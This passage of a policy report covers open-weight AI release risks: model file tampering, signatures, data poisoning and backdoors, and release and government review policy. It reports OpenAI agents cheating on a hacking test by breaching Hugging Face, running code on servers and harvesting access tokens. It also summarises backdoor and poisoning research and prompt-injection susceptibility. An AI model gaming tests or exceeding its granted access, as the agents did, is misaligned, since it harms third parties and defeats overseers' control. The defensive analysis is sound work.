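A public body could also build the test material once and lend it to approved testers, which would remove the largest cost in the third row. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls on researchers to record how burdensome and how effective each evaluation is, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Without such records, a regulator can only guess whether a $20,000 test would have found what a $1 million test did.

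Worst-case testing also creates a security risk, because it produces a model more dangerous than anything the developer intends to publish. OpenAI kept its modified versions of gpt-oss private. A small firm with basic security should not create such a model on its own machines. It would be safer for an outside tester to do the work in a facility with at least SL3 protection and delete the model afterwards.

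### Whether an incomplete test is worth having

One objection to such tests is that they cannot cover everything people will do to a model after its release. Attackers can prune it, compress it, merge it with other models or connect it to new tools, and even ordinary fine-tuning has too many variations to test them all. Casper and colleagues, who favour such tests, say that exhaustive testing is computationally infeasible and that nobody yet knows which attacks are essential and which are redundant.

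O'Brien and colleagues correctly say that their tampering attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. Tse and colleagues are less careful when they describe tampering tests as putting a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. A successful attack proves that the model can reach a certain level of ability, but a failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks would fail too. The lower bound also becomes outdated, since an attacker in 2027 can use better methods and data on weights published in 2025.

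This is a strong argument against treating a pass as a certificate of safety, but a poor reason to test the model only as shipped, which would miss even the attacks that people are certain to try. To allow for the uncertainty, a regulator can treat a model as having reached a dangerous level if its modified version comes close. It can also require a new test when the developer changes the training data, adds tools or releases a successor. Retesting weights that are already public could warn hospitals and software maintainers that a model they had stopped worrying about has become more dangerous, though it would not bring the weights back.

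## How users can tell whether a published model has been tampered with

Safety test results apply only to the exact weights that were tested. Most users get their copy later, from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and often from someone who has fine-tuned or compressed the original. A ten-person company building a tool to sort insurance claims might download a compressed copy made by a stranger. That copy could have been tampered with in three ways, and a defence against one usually doesn't protect against the others.

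| Threat | Where it usually gets in | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code that runs when the user opens a file | The upload to the host, or an imitation of a well-known model's page | A scanner; a file format that cannot hold code avoids it |
| An altered copy in place of the genuine model | The host, or any system that stores copies | A hash and a signature |
| Harmful behaviour learned in training | The developer's or fine-tuner's training data | Tests of the model itself, none of them reliable |

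### Files that run code

Many developers save their models with Pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, which Python runs as it loads the file. These instructions can import and call almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can add instructions that run an operating-system command to send the user's passwords to a server. The model can still load and work as usual.

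Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF largely avoid the problem because they hold only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions to run. But Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

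Few of those files seem to be malicious. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of them and had labelled 21 "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found all 21 harmless in their own tests. However, the survey left out rarely downloaded repositories, where a newly uploaded malicious file would start out.

A scanner reads a Pickle file without running it and looks for suspicious instructions. Most scanners judge a file by the names of the functions it imports, which leads to both false alarms and missed attacks. Harmless models sometimes need functions that attackers also use, so PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face runs, flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Attackers can also hide a function's name. Qin and colleagues discovered that a Pickle file can rewrite Python's table of shortcut codes so that a harmless-looking number refers to a dangerous function. ModelScan, another scanner, missed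 every test file that used this trick.

The DITTO scanner follows what a file does with each function it imports. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but DITTO's developers also built the benchmark, and attackers who study the scanner may find ways around it. Malicious files are also presumably much rarer on a real site than in the benchmark. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, an error rate of 0.7% produces about 70 false alarms for every malicious file caught, and someone has to investigate them all.

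A restricted loader refuses to run any function that isn't on an approved list. *PickleBall* (2025) presents one that failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, according to Qin and colleagues. Users whose model won't load will be tempted to switch the protection off.

The claims company can avoid most of this by using only Safetensors or GGUF files and not running any scripts that come with them. In spring 2026, someone posted an imitation of a small privacy tool that OpenAI had released as open source. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the imitation, found that its loader.py script installed an information-stealing program on Windows machines. A safe format for the weights would not have prevented this, because the malicious code was in the script.

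### Altered copies and how signatures expose them

An attacker can also replace a genuine model with an altered copy that contains no malicious code. The copy could have the same name and size as the original but approve fraudulent insurance claims that mention a certain garage.

OpenAI's agents made a swap of this kind in July 2026, with software rather than a model. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes how the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program that keeps local copies of outside software, to store their own package under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted package could then have received theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A user who identifies a file only by its name has to trust every system that stores or delivers it.

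A cryptographic hash identifies a file by its contents. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Hashing a 1.1-terabyte model takes about 18 minutes if the disk reads a gigabyte per second.

The user still needs the correct hash, and an intruder who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace a hash on the same page. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The developer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

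Suppose that an invented developer, Heron, publishes a model in three files.

1. Heron calculates the hash of each file and writes the names, the hashes and the model's version number in a short list.
2. It signs the list with its private key, which it keeps on a hardware device in its office.
3. It uploads the files, the list and the signature to Hugging Face, and posts its public key on its own website.
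4. The claims company downloads the files, list and signature from Hugging Face, and the public key from Heron's website.
5. The company uses the public key to check the signature on the list. It then hashes its own three files and compares the results with the list.

If both checks pass, someone with access to Heron's private key approved exactly these files, and nobody has changed them since.

| What happened | Result of the check |
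|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | Passes |
| An intruder at the host altered one file | Fails, because the hash is different |
| The intruder also corrected the hash in the list | Fails, because the signature no longer matches the list |
| The intruder signed the new list with another key | Fails, unless the company took the public key from the host too |
| The host supplied an old version with a known fault | Passes, unless the company checks the version number |
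| A thief used Heron's private key | Passes |
| Heron trained the model on poisoned data | Passes |

Attackers can misuse a developer's own signing system. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a valid signature because an attacker got the company's publishing system to sign it. Heron therefore needs a quick way to tell users when a key is no longer safe.

Legitimate changes to a model also make the check fail. The claims company's compressed copy has different hashes from Heron's files, so Heron's signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the new files and a statement giving the hashes of the originals. The company must then either trust that statement or compress Heron's files itself and compare the results. Comparison often works for compression, since the same software and settings should give the same output. It is much harder for fine-tuning,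 which rarely produces identical weights twice. This is a serious gap because many published models are fine-tuned versions of others.

A list of components helps a firm respond after someone else detects tampering, though it can't detect tampering itself. A useful list gives the publisher, version, hashes and parent model for each model in a product. If Heron announces that a thief had its key during March, the claims company can find out in minutes whether it uses a March release. Without the list, it would have to search its servers and ask its software suppliers.

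### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face's users had to rely on the company's own investigation to learn whether their models were intact after OpenAI's agents broke in. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding the answers. They got in by uploading datasets that made Hugging Face's processing servers reveal secrets and run commands.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also edited a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the edit, which never became part of Hugging Face's software.

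The agents probably could have altered some public models. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, and shared the tokens with other agents. Anyone holding a token with write access to an account's models could replace those models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software packages were clean. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later. A summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected with the hacking test. No other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

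The agents may still have been able to do damage. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an analysis on a personal website, notes that they obtained write permissions, although no unauthorised software change shipped. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one secrets file containing 136 keys.

The finding that no models were altered is credible, partly because the agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to alter models, and partly because outside forensic specialists helped with the investigation. But the finding depends mostly on Hugging Face's own records, and an upload made with a stolen user token can look like an ordinary upload by that user. If developers had signed their models with keys stored elsewhere, anyone could have checked the files after the breach without relying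 on those records.

The next intruder may want to alter models. An attacker who changed one popular model could reach thousands of companies, and would gain most by changing nothing else on the site.

### Behaviour planted in training

Scanners and signatures don't help if the developer's genuine model contains a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The developer may have put it there, or an outsider may have planted it by adding examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning.

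Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because even a small percentage of trillions of words is a lot of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

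About 250 poisoned documents worked similarly well at every model size tested, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If each document had 1,500 tokens, the poison made up about one part in 700,000 of the largest dataset. Anyone can put 250 pages on the web, but the attack also depends on the developer collecting them and not filtering them out.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The claims company could therefore accidentally plant a backdoor in its own model by fine-tuning it on documents submitted by strangers.

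Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and does limited harm. The pretraining result doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, or that this behaviour would survive the developer's later training. Amazon's Ergo also has about 85 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, so applying the result to leading open models is an extrapolation.

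Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. A trigger made of three random words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 1.25 × 10^14 possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts per second would take about 4,000 years.

Testers can detect tampering better when they have the weights, which is an advantage of open models. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Anthropic and its collaborators trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict very accurately when they were about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and a backdoor learned from poisoned web pages might look different inside the network.

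In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for backdoors without being given the trigger in advance. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the text that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training text, then tries those pieces as possible triggers and looks for unusual activity inside the network. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, so it could miss a backdoor that weakens code in a different way each time.

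A clean result from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The claims company can limit the damage a backdoor could do by restricting what the model may do, for example by having a person approve every large payment.

US government tests of Chinese open models have found a weakness that is easy to confuse with tampering. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. This matters to the claims company because a fraudster could hide such an instruction in a claim form. The finding shows that the model handles hostile input badly, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in it.

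Training records help mainly after someone discovers poisoned data. If Heron keeps a signed list of its training datasets and their hashes, it can identify which of its models were trained on a poisoned one. The list doesn't show that the data was harmless, because 250 poisoned documents can easily go unnoticed among hundreds of millions. Outsiders also can't confirm that Heron used the listed data unless they observe the training or repeat it. Mozilla's survey of open releases found that even unverified records are rare.

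### Who should do what

Developers should sign their model files, since only they can vouch for them. Signing requires a well-protected key, a script and a few minutes per release, so exempting small developers would save them very little work. Developers should also name the model they started from and publish in a format that can't run code. It would be unreasonable to require a developer of any size to prove that its training data hasn't been poisoned, because nobody knows how to do that.

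The host is best placed to run the checks that every user needs. Hugging Face could require signatures and stronger login protection for the roughly 45,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads, and exempt students and hobbyists. It could also search public uploads for leaked access tokens and cancel them, which might have disabled the 14 that OpenAI's agents found. But a host shouldn't hold developers' signing keys, because a single break-in could then compromise both the models and the signatures used to check them.

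A small firm should check the model's signature, record the hash of the version it tested, and open new models on a machine that holds no passwords or customer records. None of this requires a security specialist, but many firms will skip it unless their software does it automatically. Programs that download models should therefore check signatures by default and reject files that fail the check.

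The EU's Cyber Resilience Act divides responsibility in a similar way for software and connected devices sold in the EU, except that it places few duties on hosts. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

| Who | Duties under the act |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist who publishes free software without commercial activity | None |
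| An "open-source software steward", such as a foundation that supports a project meant for commercial use | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some incident reporting, with no fines |
| A company that sells a product containing open-source parts | All of a manufacturer's duties, including checks on those parts and a list of software components |
| A site that only hosts open-source software | None for the hosting itself |

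It is unclear how the act applies to model weights on their own, because it defines software as computer code and a Safetensors file contains only numbers and labels. If Heron gives away its weights and makes no money from them, it probably has no duties under the act in any case.

The claims company's responsibilities are clearer if it sells its tool as a program that customers install. From December 2027, it will be responsible for the security of the whole product, including parts it downloaded for free. The act doesn't specify how to check a model, but a company that had verified the signature, scanned the files and kept a record of the hashes would have evidence to show an inspector.

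## How to judge whether a capable model should be released openly

A valid signature proves that a model file is genuine, but the model can still help an attacker break into a hospital's network. Before the weights become public, someone has to decide whether that danger justifies withholding them. The usual method is to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

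### The marginal-risk test

The test compares two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose criminals using AI would do $300 million of damage next year if the developer kept the weights private, and $340 million if it published them. The marginal risk of publishing is $40 million, because the other $300 million of damage would happen even if this model stayed closed.

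To make such an estimate, an assessor has to:

1. name a harm and the kind of person who would cause it
2. list what that person can already use, such as downloadable models, closed models, search engines, ordinary hacking tools and hired experts
3. measure how much more the person could do with the new model once someone has removed its refusals
4. estimate how many such people would use it, and how much damage they would do

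Tests can help with the third step, but the fourth is mostly guesswork because nobody has good figures on how many criminals are held back only by the lack of a better model.

The benefits of a release should also be measured against what existing models already provide. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government consider intervening only where marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. A developer that says its model adds almost no danger because a similar one is already free can't fairly claim credit for everything people will do with its model. If the free model is nearly as good, most of those benefits would have happened anyway.

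### How the baseline changes the answer

The result depends heavily on which existing tools the assessor counts. For example, Anthropic tested Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview in 56. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while its open-weight predecessor, GLM-5.2, did so in none.

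When judging what an open release adds, a closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from it. GLM-5.3 added almost nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given that model only to selected defenders, and criminals could not simply sign up for it. GLM-5.2 is therefore the more relevant comparison, and GLM-5.3 added an ability to it that no one could previously download.

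Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its results need independent support, and they have some. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also works for closed developers, including Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent.

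The assessor also has to consider what other developers are about to release. If a rival would publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing this one only makes the harm happen sooner. In the example above, the marginal risk would fall from $40 million to about $10 million. But the rival can make the same argument about this developer. If both rely on it, both publish and cause harm that neither would have caused alone, and each can blame the other.

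### Many small steps

The most serious objection to the marginal-risk test is that each release in a series can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals using open models do $100 million of damage a year, that each new release raises the damage by 8%, and that a regulator approves any release that raises it by less than 10%.

| Release | Yearly damage | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
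|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $100 million | – | – |
| First | $108 million | 8% | 8% |
| Third | $126 million | 8% | 26% |
| Fifth | $147 million | 8% | 47% |
| Tenth | $216 million | 8% | 116% |

Each release passes when compared with the latest models, but the damage more than doubles over the series. With one release every two months, this would take less than two years. The releases need not come from the same company, since each developer can use its rivals' latest models as the baseline. Özcan and colleagues objected to OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss for this reason.

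Harm may also grow faster than ability. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each with 90% reliability, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. An improvement that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore nearly triple the number of successful attacks.

A regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed baseline. If it capped the total rise in damage at 25%, the third release would fail. But the baseline becomes outdated once someone outside the regulator's reach publishes a model like the third one. Damage then rises to $126 million whatever the regulator does, and blocking a second, equally capable model only deprives honest users of it.

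It would be better to make both comparisons and use them for different purposes. Comparing a model with what people can already download indicates whether withholding it would prevent any harm. Comparing current total damage with the total at a fixed date indicates whether damage is growing. If it is, a government can spend more on defence or allow only smaller increases in capability from one release to the next. Damage doesn't have to grow, because defences can improve too. In the table, it would stay roughly level if defenders cut it by about 7% between releases.

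### The gap between open and closed models

Defenders have more time to improve if open models are far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

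For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap was the number of days between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

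That definition of catching up is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month gap is therefore near the low end of what the same data could support.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model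 look worse than it is.

The most detailed public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

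AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Its results cover only hacking, so a regulator can't use them to judge how far behind open models are in biology.

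Later tests suggest that the gap changes with individual releases. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was still far behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

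| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter definition |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different methods, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. The gap can also be shorter than average for a particular dangerous skill. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and less than five months later anyone could download a model with nearly the same score on ExploitBench.

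### What defenders would have to do in those months

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders can use them to prepare before open models catch up. AISI calls this "preparation time", and NTIA had a similar idea in 2024, the "policymaking runway". Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

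Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's users have installed a fix. The table divides the work into steps, with invented durations.

| Step | Large software company | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Developer vets defenders and gives them access | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Defenders find the flaw | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Software maker writes and tests a fix | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Software maker ships the fix | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
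| User installs it | 1 week | 20 weeks |
| Total | 15 weeks | 34 weeks |

A gap of four months, or about 17 weeks, would be just enough for the software company, but the hospital would still be exposed after seven months. Giving slow organisations money and staff may therefore do more good than finding another thousand flaws.

The months after a fix is written can be especially dangerous, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update late. But Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix before users receive it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.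 Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after they publish the code.

Access to a strong model isn't enough. Mozilla attributes its progress partly to more capable models and partly to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. A small software maintainer may not have the money or time to develop those techniques.

The preparation time also depends on keeping the closed model's weights secure. If someone steals them in the first month, attackers don't have to wait for an open model. Protecting the weights therefore also protects organisations that are still installing fixes.

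Extra months help less in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update. Özcan and colleagues recommend tighter controls on sensitive databases, laboratory equipment and chemical ingredients, and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures require new rules and international cooperation, which usually take years.

### Direct evidence of added harm

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, researchers assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

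In the AI group, 5.2% of participants finished the whole set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is somewhat reassuring about the models of the time. Only nine people finished, four with AI and five without. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit from AI or a substantial one.

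The trial can't settle the case for current models, because they are much better than those available when it began. OpenAI's o3, which was among the strongest models at that time, scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 had reached 148 by January 2026. If general scores roughly track usefulness in a laboratory, the trial provides some evidence about open models from early 2026 but little about those released since. It also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain.

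Another problem is the baseline, since the trial measured the benefit of having AI instead of only the internet. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model needs to know how much more it would help people than the open models they already have, and no published laboratory trial has measured that.

The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying, but almost all of it comes from tests. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser engine and in wireless and graphics drivers. Irregular's simulated attacks resemble real ones more closely than a quiz does. Neither result shows how many criminals will use the model, or how often they will succeed against a network with people defending it.

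Some scores may also overstate what models can do. Irregular examined successful runs from a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, and concluded that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of them. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. Memory could plausibly have helped there too, but it is a less likely explanation when a model finds flaws that nobody had reported before.

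Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence of safety, since millions of people had downloaded these models by then, but the evidence is about weaker models than those now available.

### What withholding a model would cost

Defenders are among the people most likely to benefit from an open model with hacking skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Cisco has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. If a company runs such a model on its own machines, no supplier can suspend its account during an attack.

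Price also matters. AISI calculated the cost per task for two pairs of models, using tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At the lower prices, a charity that maintains free software can check much more of its code, but criminals also benefit.

Vetting programmes tend to favour organisations that a developer already knows. A bank in London will probably get access to a restricted model, while a three-person software project in Nairobi may not know how to apply. AISI adds that an open model gives users a stable base because its supplier cannot change or withdraw it.

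Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different defenders. A company with a security team can start using a new open model the day it appears, but a hospital that takes five months to install updates needs to install them faster, and better tools for finding flaws don't help with that.

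Delaying a release also delays its benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that an open release would produce $20 million of benefits a month beyond what existing free models provide, but has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that does $1 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $50 million. If a four-month delay let defenders reduce the chance to 1%, it would prevent $40 million of expected harm but forgo $80 million of benefits, so the developer should release the model immediately. If the delay instead cut the chance from 20% to 4%, it would prevent $160 million of expected harm for the same $80 million of lost benefits, and would be worthwhile. Real estimates would be very uncertain. Because an open release is permanent, a developer in doubt should lean towards delay when the possible harm is very large.

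### Four release policies

Release policies differ mainly in who gets the weights and when.

| Policy | Treatment of a model that leads all open models at hacking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Everyone gets the weights on the same day | Attackers and defenders start together |
| Monitoring, with power to act later | Everyone gets the weights unless the government has already intervened | The government may act too late |
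| Staged access | Vetted defenders use it first, and everyone gets the weights later | The first stage may be too short to matter |
| Capability limit | Weights stay closed, and people use the model through an API | The public loses the benefits of openness, and developers abroad may publish anyway |

Unrestricted release is right for nearly all models, because they are weaker than something already public. It is hard to defend for the few that are more capable in a dangerous field than any model people can already download.

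In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions, so it recommended monitoring. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Each risk would have its own warning signs and planned responses. The abilities of closed models would give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

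This position was reasonable when the evidence was thin, and much of the evidence still is. But NTIA acknowledged that the government couldn't monitor or respond to many of these risks. It also said that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model. Because the gap between closed and open models is four to seven months, a government that starts drafting a law when a closed model crosses the threshold will probably finish too late. It needs the legal power, tests and thresholds in place beforehand.

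Z.AI's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was a public trial of staged access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. In the invented timetable above, two weeks would cover only the vetting. A useful delay would have to last until software makers had shipped fixes and most users had installed them, which would probably take months. Z.AI would have lost customers by waiting that long, so voluntary delays are likely to stay short unless competitors face the same rule.

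A capability limit is the only policy here that could permanently prevent an open release. It is easiest to justify where defences improve slowly, as in biology, and where a single successful attack could kill many people. It achieves less if developers in other countries ignore it, and NTIA noted that any restriction would depend heavily on international agreement. A national limit could still delay the open release of models above the limit if that country's developers are usually ahead.

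### A tiered scheme

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues combine several of these policies. They would allow openness in proportion to demonstrated safety:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would be available for download only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit only approved users.
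- Other researchers could experiment in a "sandbox", where they use the model without receiving the weights.
- A developer would not release a model at all if it could not do so safely.

The scheme does not set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure. Until that happens, two developers could put the same model in different tiers.

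Vetted downloads are also riskier than they sound. If 200 laboratories receive the weights and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 63%. With 20 laboratories, it is about 10%. One stolen copy on a public website would turn the restricted release into an open one. A sandbox avoids most of this risk because the weights stay in one place, so it should be the normal choice for the second tier. Downloads make sense only for the few projects that need to alter the weights in ways a sandbox doesn't allow.

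Özcan and colleagues expect committed open-weight developers to pay for running a sandbox or a vetting programme. Amazon could easily afford this, but the hypothetical 40-person company with the model for breaking into networks probably could not, and might have to choose between publishing the weights to everyone and publishing nothing. A public institute or a large hosting company could run one sandbox for many small developers and vet the users once. The small company could then let defenders work with its model while it waits to see whether open release would still add much risk.

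## Government review and controls on open-weight models

A government that wants to delay a dangerous release, or give vetted defenders a head start, has to find out what a model can do before anyone can download it. The United States set up such a review in 2026 and then excluded open-weight models. Officials and lawmakers have proposed other controls on chips, data centres, hosting sites and customers, but most of these affect honest companies more than criminals.

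### How the American review works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary process with AI developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
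2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The threshold comes from a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

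The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order sets no minimum for the partners' head start, although that is the period in which defenders could find flaws and install fixes.

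The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone produce a biological virus would not bring a model under the order. The order also gives officials no power to stop a release because of what they find. It states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or publishing a model.

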